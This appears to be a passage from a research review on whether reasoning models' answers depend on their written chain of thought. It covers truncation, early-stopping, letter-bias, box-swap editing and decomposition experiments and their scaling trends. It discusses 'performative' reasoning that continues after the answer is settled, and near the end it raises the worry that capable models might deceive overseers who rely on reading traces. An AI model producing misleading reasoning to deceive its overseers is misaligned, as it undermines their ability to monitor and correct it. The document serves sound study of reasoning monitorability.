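The 2023 traces averaged four sentences, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. One benchmark was MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU in which reviewers have marked the faulty questions. The other was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The experimenters cut each trace between paragraphs and tried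 to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- They forced the model to answer from the partial trace.
- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to name the final answer.
- They gave the partial trace to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named the answer that the text pointed to or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet point to one.

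On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the outside reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions, since MMLU mostly requires recalling a fact and GPQA Diamond requires several steps of inference. They call reasoning "performative" when the model already has its answer but the text continues as if it did not.

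They measured this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near zero means that forced answers improved about as fast as the outside reader's answers, but two equally flat curves would also give zero. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the benchmarks was much weaker, at 0.334 and 0.185, so some of its reasoning on the hard GPQA questions also fits their description of performative. The score depends on how early the outside reader names an answer, and it can't replace the same-answer rate.

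Traces on the same benchmark can behave very differently. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90% from the first step. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 had reached 90% before the model identified the difference between the versions at step 38 and changed its answer. The probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, a mostly easy benchmark, and was below 90% at some point in the rest.

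Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, compared five tasks using one model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They cut its reasoning traces after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and found the earliest cut from which the answer stayed the same. That point was most often near the start of the trace on NaturalQuestions (factual questions), around 80% of the way through on GSM8K (grade-school math) and MATH-500 (competition math), and near 90% on GPQA Diamond and the 2024 AIME competition. Since the model and the cutting method were the same throughout, this is good evidence that the task itself affects when an answer settles.

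Their attempts to stop the model early support the same conclusion. One method ended the reasoning as soon as several consecutive forced answers agreed.

| Task | Accuracy with full trace | Accuracy when stopped early | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
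| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

Stopping early did not reduce the model's accuracy on factual questions. On the hard tasks, the stopping rule saved the most tokens but also reduced accuracy the most, because it stopped the model at answers that would later have changed.

### How often the answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that Qwen3-4B's predicted answer changed in only 32% of queries. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures combine four tasks that gave very different results.

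| Task | Queries | Answer never changed, raw | Answer never changed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Numerical answer | 500 | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Search query | 1,000 | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Tool selection | 1,000 | 97.7% | 98.8% |

When tasks are weighted by their number of queries, the answer changes in about 31% of cases in the smoothed figures, which leave out brief flips, and in 37% in the raw figures. The smoothed result is close to the reported 32%. The mix of tasks affects the result more than the smoothing does. Without tool selection, the smoothed share rises to about 43%, and for numerical problems alone it is over 76%.

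The average of 760 tokens needs even more care, because roughly a quarter of it may come from about 12 of the 1,000 tool-selection traces, the ones in which the answer changed after smoothing. The average is close to the plain average of the smoothed figures for the four tasks (867, 1,193, 107 and 856 tokens), and those figures seem to cover only traces in which the answer changed at least once. If the answer never changes, the whole trace comes after the decision, so including such traces would put the share of late tokens in tool selection near 100%, but the paper gives 57%.

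Tool selection was almost as stable in the five other models tested, with no change in at least 96% of traces after smoothing. The models chose one tool from a fixed list, and the tools took no arguments. A request to look something up may point to a search tool so clearly that no reasoning is needed. An agent can therefore choose a tool immediately but still depend on its reasoning to decide how to use it. Qwen3-4B's answers changed more in the search task, where it had to write the query itself, than in tool selection.

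The search result also depends on the threshold for counting two queries as the same, which was a similarity of 0.9. When the experimenters stopped Qwen3-4B at random points, early enough to save 91% of the tokens, its queries had an average similarity of 0.902 to the final ones. With so many queries near the threshold, a slightly higher one could reclassify many matches as changes.

Early stopping confirms the difference between multiple choice and numerical problems. Skipping the trace lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on multiple choice and 60.3 on numerical problems. The model depended heavily on part of the numerical trace, but much of it was dispensable. Stopping when a trained probe detected that the answer had settled saved 41% of the tokens on numerical problems and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but saving 58% lowered it by 20.5 points.

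### A sudden change within a trace

An average over many traces can rise slowly even if every trace changes abruptly. Suppose each of 100 traces has no influence on the answer until one decisive sentence, after which the forced answer always matches the final one. If the decisive sentences are spread evenly from beginning to end, the truncation curve is a straight line. A reader could easily wrongly conclude from it that each sentence contributes a little to the answer.

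*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* examined single traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, the 2025 AIME competition, ZebraLogic logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. After each sentence of a trace, the experimenters made the model answer and recorded the probability it gave that answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in this probability the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. After most sentences, the probability was close to either its level without a trace or its final level.

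Some traces went through other answers before the final one. The model gave these temporary answers an average probability of 0.69 before it dropped them, and traces that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Different traces for the same MATH-500 problem often included the same temporary answers, which suggests that these answers were intermediate results rather than noise from forcing an answer.

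The experimenters also corrupted numbers in AIME traces from gpt-oss-20b. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they left the text before the boundary intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. With half of the numbers changed, the rates were 27% and 72%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since removing the later text also removes any correct repetition of the numbers, but it still supports the claim that the earlier part matters more. The later text did have some influence when badly corrupted, so finding when the answer settles does not establish that the text after that point has no effect.

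The position of the boundary varied more between model families than between tasks. Gemma's boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found that task difficulty made the difference, but the two studies selected their traces differently. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removed the easy recall questions that produced the flat curves on MMLU-Redux. Plausibly, task difficulty largely determines whether a model needs its trace, and when it does, the model family's typical writing style largely determines how much text follows the boundary.

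### Hard questions with early answers

On some hard questions, the model settles on a wrong answer early. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* also used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, on which accuracy was only 5.2%. The smoothed answer never changed in 48.9% of those traces, compared with 27.2% on the 2026 AIME competition, where accuracy was 72.7%. Low accuracy therefore does not always make a model rely on its trace.

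Forecasting gives the clearest example. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model built to predict news events, on open-ended questions that it answers in a few words. They used only the no-text baseline, giving the model an empty block of thinking and making it answer at once. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with free reasoning. The forced answer matched the most common full-reasoning answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two further sets that differed from the training data. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise.

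Reasoning changed about a third of the answers on the main test set but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. As with LogiQA, many of the changes did not improve accuracy. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended with the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over different forced answers. In the third with the narrowest spread, where the model strongly favored one answer, accuracy was 54% without reasoning and 56% with it. Accuracy rose from 35% to 39% in the middle third and from 9% to 13% in the third with the widest spread. The correct answer appeared in 16% of the prompts in the narrowest group but only 5% of those in the widest. The researchers conclude that the questions in the widest group need more evidence and that more reasoning won't help.

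A question can be hard because it takes many steps or because the model lacks a fact. Writing helps with a long calculation because the model can store intermediate results in the text and use them later, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model's training. If the finance director's executor was never given the loan agreement, it can only guess the debt limit, and its guess may stay the same however much of the plan is removed.

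Mathematics problems also produce settled wrong answers. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and found that 65% to 67% of the thinking in correct traces, and 59% in wrong traces, came after the answer had settled. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) instead let the model continue from partial traces and counted how often it reached the original final answer. Wrong answers were sometimes at least as stable as correct ones, which the paper takes as a sign that models can settle on a wrong answer very early. An executor that returns the same answer after every cut may therefore be consistently wrong.

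### Comparing results across experiments

In most of these experiments, answers to recall questions settle earlier than answers that take several steps of computation. The exact positions at which answers settle are much harder to compare. Two other papers study early stopping and measure settlement in their own ways. *Settle* (2026) trains models to recognize when to stop, and *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) covers five models and five benchmarks.

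| Source | Cuts | What counts as settled | Share of trace written by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | Every sentence | No later change | Most often about 80% on MATH-500 |
| *Settle* | Repeated forced answers | Correct at every later cut | Median of 19% to 32% on MATH-500 |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | Every sentence | Largest rise in confidence | 13% to 23% for Gemma, 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b |
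| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Every reasoning step | First match with the final answer | 48% to 59% |
| *Concise-9B* | Every 2,048 tokens | No later change | 33% to 35% in correct traces |

The first two rows concern the same benchmark, but their figures differ by a factor of at least two, partly because they count different traces. *Settle* calculates its median only over traces that reach a stable correct answer before the end, which were 84% to 88% of the total. Liu and Wang also include traces in which the answer is wrong or appears only at the last moment.

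Trace length also affects the percentage. The model that Liu and Wang used wrote about 1,960 tokens per MATH-500 problem, while Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,150 in *Settle*. If both had settled on an answer after 900 tokens, that would be 46% of the way through the shorter trace and 22% of the way through the longer one. A model that spends longer checking a finished answer will seem to decide earlier, even if it needed just as much text to find it.

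*Stop When Reasoning Converges* counts an answer as settled when it first matches the final answer, which makes it look settled earlier than counting from the last change would. A model that guesses among four options will match its final answer a quarter of the time before it has reasoned. If it then abandons that answer and returns to it near the end, the first match falls at the start of the trace and the last change near the end. The paper reports that 41% to 52% of tokens come after the model has "committed", but being committed in this sense is weaker than the word usually implies, because the model can still change its answer.

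When cuts are widely spaced, such as one forced answer every 2,048 tokens, the answer can appear to settle too early because the experimenter misses a change that reverses before the next cut. It can also appear to settle too late, because an answer that settles just after one cut isn't recorded until the next. If the trace is shorter than 2,048 tokens, the method can't locate the change at all. Cutting at every sentence avoids these errors, but it takes much more compute and picks up more of the brief flips that smoothing is meant to remove.

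Results on GPQA Diamond differ across several of the experiments. Liu and Wang find that answers most often settle around 90% of the way through the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's forced answers start near chance accuracy and improve gradually. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the smoothed answer never changes in 43.8% of traces. Among traces that passed the filter for useful reasoning, Gemma typically reaches its commitment boundary within the first quarter. A figure for one model can't be carried over to another, even on the same benchmark, so a supervisor who wants to know when her executor's answer settles has to test that executor on questions like hers.

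## Whether dependence shrinks as models grow

A supervisor who has tested one executor will probably replace it with a larger model soon, and the 2023 experiments suggest that larger models depend less on what they write. In both those experiments and the later ones that check this claim, the tested models wrote the reasoning traces themselves. Part of the trend also appears in other models. However, the score used to measure dependence mostly follows accuracy, and on a task that models can't do without writing, larger models depend more on what they write.

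### The 2023 size comparison

Lanham and colleagues expected larger models to depend less on their traces. A model gains little from a trace when it can already predict the answer with confidence, and larger models can do this on more questions. Researchers call it "inverse scaling" when something gets worse as models grow.

They tested one family of assistant models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They used the no-text baseline as a stand-in for the full curve, which takes more compute to measure.

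On seven of the eight tasks, the 13B model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175B model did. On most tasks, the share of changed answers fell steadily from 13B to 175B. Models smaller than 13B did not fit this trend. On every task except AQuA and LogiQA, the 13B model changed its answer more often than any other model in the family. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't use a trace, because they gained little or no accuracy from writing one.

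As model size increases, the same-answer rate typically falls to a low point and then rises again. The paper concludes that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task, which is a narrower claim than "smaller models are more faithful".

The addition problems gave a cleaner result. The same-answer rate was higher for easier sums, and it rose with model size on every version of the task, from 2 numbers to 16. One of the 175B model's traces shows why length matters. To add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34, the model wrote the subtotals 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then the total, 492. Without the trace, the model would have to keep track of those subtotals internally. A sum such as 264 + 964 has far fewer intermediate results to store.

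Using the 0% cut as a stand-in weakens this comparison. Lanham and colleagues support it with the ranking of the eight tasks, which comes from the 175B model alone. That ranking doesn't establish that the 0% cut also ranks models of different sizes correctly.

### Replication and letter bias

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with open models. They couldn't use the original models because Anthropic offered outside users only one model size. They tested three model families: Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B); FLAN-T5 together with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion parameters); and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). They used the same eight multiple-choice benchmarks and sampling settings as the 2023 experiment.

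The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without a trace on at least 98% of the questions in every benchmark, because it chose the same letter almost regardless of the question. Its accuracy with a trace was 20% to 29%, about what guessing would achieve. Under the 2023 paper's interpretation, such high agreement would instead indicate that the model's reasoning was almost entirely post-hoc.

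Shuffling the answer choices reveals this pattern. On ARC Challenge, the smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without the trace 99.8% of the time when the choices were in the same order in both conditions. When Bentham and colleagues ordered the choices differently in the two conditions and compared the content of the chosen answers, the rate fell to 23.0%.

Their main correction divides the same-answer rate by a measure of letter bias:

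Corrected score = S₀ / N

Here S₀ is the same-answer rate at the 0% cut. N is the share of questions on which the model, answering without a trace, picks the same letter before and after a random shuffle of the choices.

Imagine three models that each answer 100 questions with four choices.

| Model | S₀ | N | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks (A) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed behavior | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
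| Always picks the correct answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

A model that always picks (A) and a model that is always correct both have an uncorrected rate of 100%. The correction distinguishes them because the correct answer keeps its letter after only a quarter of shuffles. Pure letter bias produces a corrected score of 1, and the score can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage.

After the correction, the scores of the small, weak models fell sharply, and Pythia's V-shaped curve became much shallower. Llama 2 showed the same trend under both versions of the score. FLAN-T5 showed no trend by itself, but the rate rose when Bentham and colleagues included the more capable FLAN-UL2.

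Llama 2's uncorrected rates show how strong the trend is. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the 70B model's accuracy when it writes a trace.

| Task | 7B | 13B | 70B | Accuracy gain at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 40% | 45% | 37% | +10.2 |
| LogiQA | 51% | 51% | 59% | −2.5 |
| MMLU | 59% | 63% | 56% | +11.6 |
| HellaSwag | 55% | 54% | 66% | −16.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 54% | 51% | 60% | +9.7 |
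| OpenBookQA | 61% | 66% | 74% | −6.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 65% | 69% | 77% | −3.6 |
| ARC Easy | 76% | 84% | 91% | −2.2 |

On six of the eight tasks, the 70B model kept its answer more often than either smaller model. The exceptions are AQuA and MMLU, where the largest model gained the most accuracy from reasoning and the 7B model gained none. A larger model can apparently depend more on a trace than smaller models do if it is the first in its family that can use one. The evidence is thin, because AQuA has only 254 questions and the 70B model answered only 500 MMLU questions, while the 13B model answered 3,760.

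The model size at which the trend reverses also differs between families. In the 2023 experiment, the low point was usually at 13B. Bentham and colleagues place it below 7B for Llama 2 and at 1B for Pythia. The Pythia result depends on the order of the answer choices. Averaged over the eight tasks, Pythia's same-answer rate rises from 24% at 1B to 30% at 2.8B with the original order, but falls from 36% to 29% when both conditions use the same shuffled order. These models' accuracy stays close to guessing, so the rise with the original order is poor evidence that a more capable Pythia ignores its reasoning.

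Letter bias can't affect the addition problems, because the model answers with a number. Bentham and colleagues ran these problems on Llama 2 and found the lowest same-answer rate at 13B for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. If difficulty determines the model size at which the trend reverses, it should reverse at a smaller size for the two-digit problems, which are easier. But the experiment used only three model sizes, which may be too few to detect a difference.

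### A score that follows accuracy

After Bentham and colleagues corrected the score for letter bias, it closely tracked model accuracy. The correction raised R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other explains, from 0.025 to 0.74. The uncorrected score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy because letter bias gave some very inaccurate models high scores.

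Part of this relationship comes from the correction itself. Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of four-choice questions and picks (A) on all the others, and suppose its trace never changes an answer. Then S₀ is always 1. After a shuffle, the model repeats its letter on a quarter of the questions it can answer and on all the rest, so N = a/4 + (1 − a), and the corrected score is

1 / (1 − 0.75a)

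When the trace has no influence, the score still rises from 1 if the model can answer none of the questions to 1.6 if it can answer half and 4 if it can answer all of them.

The version with different answer orders involves no division, and it was even more strongly related to accuracy (R² = 0.86). For Llama 2 on ARC Challenge, the same-answer rates were 52%, 63% and 75% from the smallest model to the largest, and the accuracies with a trace were 54%, 65% and 77%. In the imaginary model, the two numbers would be identical, because it would give the same answer on every question it can answer and on a quarter of the rest. Bentham and colleagues still prefer the ratio, because changing the order and adding a trace at the same time makes it unclear which change altered the answer.

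This undermines the score as a measure of faithfulness. If it mainly measures accuracy, every improvement in a model's ability would count as a loss of faithfulness. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful. A capable model may hold the information from its written steps in its parameters and use it whether or not it writes the steps out. The steps could then describe the model's computation correctly even though deleting them doesn't change the answer.

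The correlation is less damaging to the claim about dependence, because Lanham and colleagues predicted it. A model that is usually right without a trace has less need of one. Correct answers to the same question also match, so high accuracy with and without a trace guarantees a minimum rate of agreement. On ARC Easy, this minimum rises from 48% for Llama 2 7B to 84% for the 70B model, while the measured rates are 76% and 91%. The larger model does return more of its answers without needing the trace, but this doesn't show whether the trace is accurate.

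*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested cutting only the end of the trace and also found that larger models depended on it less than smaller ones did. The paper suggests that the larger models may have memorized the questions or may be able to finish the reasoning internally after the cut. The difference would matter to a supervisor, because memorized answers won't help with a new loan agreement. The paper also found that removing the final segment did less damage than inserting a plausible but wrong final value, which models often copied.

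### A task with known steps

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows which intermediate steps a model needs. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) avoids this problem with a puzzle whose correct steps are all known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track the letters through 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps, writing out the contents of all four boxes after each one. The experiment uses 300 problems of each length and tests 25 open models of up to 14B parameters, counting several training checkpoints and one compressed copy.

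The experiment edits a step, whereas the earlier work removes text. Suppose four boxes hold A B C D, and the model must track swaps between boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 4. After two swaps the correct contents are B C A D. The experimenter changes that line to C B A D and lets the model continue. If the model works from the edited line, it ends with D B C A. If it ignores the line and tracks the swaps from the start, it ends with the correct answer, D C B A. Any other result means the model made a separate mistake.

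In Qwen3, the rest of the trace and the answer followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6B and 97% to 100% at 14B. The ranges cover each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate rose from 27% at 1B to 98% at 12B in Gemma 3, and from 7% at 1B to 73% at 8B in Llama 3. Xin also tested the models without written steps. The table gives the results for the post-trained Qwen3 models. Guessing among the 24 possible arrangements would be right 4.2% of the time.

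| Size | Followed the edit | Correct on 24 swaps, with steps | Correct on 2 swaps, no steps | Correct on 4 or more swaps, no steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 18% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7B | 85% | 45% | 23% | 5% |
| 4B | 91% | 85% | 46% | 5% |
| 8B | 94% | 69% | 45% | 5% |
| 14B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 4% |

Larger models were much better at doing two swaps internally, but none could do four. The 12 models that Xin classes as capable at the task averaged 4.1% accuracy on four or more swaps without written steps, which is chance level. A model counts as capable if, in at least half of its unedited traces, every line was correct up to the place where the edit would go.

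To follow an edit, a model has to carry out the remaining swaps correctly, and a weak model often can't, so a low rate of following edits doesn't show that small models ignore their written steps. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B followed the edit in 16% of runs, returned to the correct answer in 4%, and gave another answer in 77%. No model returned to the correct answer in more than 6% of runs. The share of runs that followed the edit correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the steps before the edit, so this measure is also closely tied to ability.

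To address this, Xin counts only the problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. The rate for Qwen3-0.6B then rises to between 39% and 44%, still far below the 14B model's. Among the capable models, larger ones still tend to follow the edit more often (rank correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that size matters even when correctness is held fixed, which is somewhat too strong because the filter covers only the steps before the edit. A small model can get three swaps right and then make a mistake on the fourth, whether or not anyone has edited the third. It is safer to conclude that larger models carry an edit through to the answer more reliably.

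### How both results can hold

Dependence on the plan can fall or rise with model size, depending on whether the model can do the task without writing out its steps. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps that build on each other it can complete before answering, unless it writes down intermediate results. Theoretical work that Xin cites reaches the same conclusion for tasks whose steps must happen in order.

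Qwen3-14B depends less on its written steps for two-swap problems than for longer ones. With the steps, it solves practically every problem, so its same-answer rate at the 0% cut is about the same as its accuracy without steps, which is 58% on two swaps and 4% on longer problems. Across the Qwen3 family, accuracy without steps stays at chance on the longer problems, and the written steps remain necessary. On two-swap problems it rises from 9% to 58%, so someone who tested only those might conclude that dependence is disappearing.

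For a single task, this suggests three stages as models grow. The smallest models can't use written steps, larger ones need the steps and use them well, and still larger ones can do without them. The 2023 benchmarks, with models of up to 175B, mostly show the change from the second stage to the third. The longer box-swap problems show the change from the first stage to the second, and no model in that experiment was large enough to do without the steps.

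This explanation also overlooks that the two experiments measure different kinds of dependence. Removing a step tests whether the model can answer without it, while editing a step tests whether the model uses what is written there. Xin expects dependence on short traces to fall eventually, as models get better at two swaps. The largest model shows no sign of this yet. The post-trained Qwen3-14B followed the edit in 99.6% of its 1,800 edited runs, so about seven runs failed. Even if all seven were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the edit on nearly 98% of those, although it could solve 58% of the two-swap problems with no written steps. Evidently, a model that can answer without a text may still use the text when it has one.

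The format may encourage this. The prompt contains three worked examples in which each line follows from the one above, and a model that has learned the pattern will continue from whatever line it finds. Xin discusses an experiment, however, in which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted errors into mathematical reasoning for 13 models and found that larger models lost much less accuracy. Xin argues that a wrong number in a mathematics problem usually conflicts with information in the question, so a capable model can recalculate it. To recover from a box-swap edit, the model would have to redo every earlier swap. But a two-swap problem has only one earlier swap to redo, and the 14B model still followed the edit, so the learned format is probably part of the reason.

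### What is known above 14B

The box-swap results only cover models up to 14B parameters, and Xin ran the Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off. They don't show how many swaps a much larger model could track without writing out the steps, or whether a model trained to produce long traces would still follow a wrong line instead of checking it. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma models already follow nearly every edit, so only a drop in this measure could reveal a change.

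Boppana and colleagues compared the 671B DeepSeek-R1 with four Qwen2.5 models (1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B) trained on its outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's accuracy for the 1.5B model started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the 671B model, accuracy was high almost immediately and then leveled off. This fits the 2023 trend on questions that mostly require recall.

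Size alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. The probes for the 7B, 14B and 32B models performed about equally, despite a more than fourfold difference in parameters. DeepSeek-R1 also differs from the smaller models in its architecture and training, so the jump at 671B could have several causes.

Comparisons across sizes could make small models look more dependent on the missing text than they are. In the smaller models, the probe's accuracy rose over the trace while the accuracy of forced answers stayed level, and forced answers did better relative to the probe as models grew. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the inserted prompt may be the reason, since the model would not have written it itself. If so, a small model may fail to give an answer that its activations already contain. Its forced answer would then differ from its final one, and the truncation test would count this as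 dependence on the missing text.

DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA Diamond showed that even a 671B model needs written reasoning to answer some questions. Boppana and colleagues left that benchmark out of their size comparison because it was so hard for the smaller models that they tended to default to particular answer choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show how dependence changes with size on the kind of question where large models still need written reasoning.

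A more informative test would be to give models above 14B the same task at increasing lengths and record where accuracy without written steps falls to chance. On the box-swap puzzle, that limit lies between two and four swaps for 11 of the 12 capable models. The other, the 3B version of Llama 3, failed every two-swap problem. If a later model could do eight swaps without written steps, it would not need them on problems where a 14B model does. Xin likewise recommends watching accuracy without written steps as an early sign that dependence is about to fall.

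### Choosing a smaller model

Lanham and colleagues suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to use a model less capable than the best one available, especially for easier tasks. This advice is hard to follow because most users choose the best-performing model they can afford. It is also least useful for highly capable models, whose reasoning matters most to read because the main worry is that they might deceive their overseers. If larger models depend less on their traces, a good result from a smaller model offers no reassurance about them.

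One reply is that a supervisor should run the test before deciding whether to trust the reasoning. If a large model's answers on some task don't depend on its trace, she shouldn't rely on reading the trace for that task. For a high-stakes decision, she could test models of several sizes and use a smaller one that depends on its reasoning and is still accurate enough. Few people would do this for everyday work, but a bank or a hospital might accept some loss of accuracy.

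A second reply is that people give stronger models harder work, so there will always be tasks near the limit of a model's ability where it needs to write out its steps. Deception might need more steps than the task itself, which would make it more likely to appear in the text. The box-swap results support the claim about hard tasks for models up to 14B parameters. The argument about deception is a conjecture, and it assumes that harder tasks always produce more dependence. But on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-4B's answer never changed in nearly half of the traces, although the model was almost always wrong.

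A smaller model can also be both less accurate and less likely to follow edits. Going from the post-trained Qwen3-14B to the 1.7B version lowers accuracy on 24-swap problems from nearly 100% to 45%, and the share of edits followed from nearly 100% to 85%. A director who switches to a smaller executor for a question with many dependent steps could therefore get less accurate answers that are no more responsive to what is written.

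## From reasoning traces to plans and decompositions

Cutting a reasoning trace mostly removes results, while cutting an approved plan mostly removes instructions. If the television trace is cut before the multiplication, the model loses the number 0.072 and has to work it out internally. Cutting the finance director's plan after the third step removes the instruction to divide debt by earnings, but the executor already has both figures, and almost any executor would divide them anyway. The answer stays the same, which shows only that the executor didn't need that instruction.

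In the box-swap puzzle, models needed the written lines because they couldn't track four swaps internally. An executor with a shortened plan can still write out every intermediate result in its own trace, so a long calculation doesn't by itself make it depend on the plan. The plan probably matters most where it settles a choice that the executor might make differently. For example, without the step "Take earnings as the agreement defines them", an executor may use the earnings figure from the front of the annual report.

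Shortening a plan can also change the answer by leading the executor to skip steps it would otherwise have added. A plan that stops after four steps looks like a complete four-step plan, so an executor that would have checked for exceptions by itself may treat the check's absence from the list as an instruction to skip it. Traces have no close parallel, because a trace that stops halfway is usually recognizable as unfinished. A plan's truncation curve therefore reflects both the executor's ability to fill gaps, which raises the same-answer rate, and its tendency to treat the list as complete, which lowers it.

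### Cutting subquestions along with their answers

The closest truncation result comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who truncated a model's own subquestions and answers. The model had the same base model as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, and answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four tasks. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, and the structure of StrategyQA questions suggests the steps. Lanham and colleagues also used the other two tasks, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, in their 2023 experiment.

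The model produced its reasoning in three ways.

- In ordinary chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in free text.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote a subquestion, answered it, and went on to the next, all in one context. A context is the text that the model has in front of it, and here it included the original question throughout.
- In factored decomposition, it wrote a list of subquestions, and the experimenters put each one to the model in a separate context without the original question. The subanswers then went back to the first context, where the model could use them to rewrite the remaining subquestions. Once it signaled that it had enough, a final prompt combined the original question with all the subquestions and subanswers.

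One question was whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. The model generated subquestions about when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004, and answered yes. When the subquestions were answered in separate contexts, the context for Paramore's date did not mention The Shins.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the decompositions after each subquestion-subanswer pair, starting with no pairs, and had the model answer without further reasoning. They measured truncation sensitivity as the area over the curve, on a scale of 0 to 100.

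| | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Normal accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Separate contexts nearly doubled the sensitivity to truncation. The score of 20.5 understates this sensitivity, because the questions from HotpotQA and StrategyQA had only two answer choices, which limits how high the score can go. The difference between the methods was smaller on TruthfulQA, and answers to OpenBookQA's elementary science questions were the least sensitive to truncation under every method.

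However, decomposition with separate contexts improved accuracy less than ordinary reasoning did. With worked examples in the prompt but no reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Ordinary reasoning added 6.3 points, and this kind of decomposition added only 2.1.

### Why separate contexts may raise dependence

Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected decomposition to make reasoning harder to ignore because its parts are clearly related. A later subquestion may copy an earlier subanswer word for word, and the final answer often follows plainly from the subanswers. But the parts are just as clearly related when the model answers all the subquestions in a single context, and there decomposition raised truncation sensitivity by only 0.9 points. Clear structure therefore can't explain most of the further 8.8-point increase when the subquestions are answered in separate contexts.

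The content of the subanswers may be a better explanation. Suppose the model would answer "yes" to the question about the two bands with no reasoning at all. If it does all its reasoning in one context, it can produce dates that fit this answer, so the full text also leads to "yes". If it dates Paramore in a separate context, without being asked to compare the bands, the date may contradict its first guess. The text can change the answer only if it contains something that counts against that guess. The results with a suggested answer fit this explanation, since a wrong suggestion did much less damage when the model answered the subquestions without seeing it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give isolation as a reason to expect less biased reasoning, so using it to explain the truncation result is an inference.

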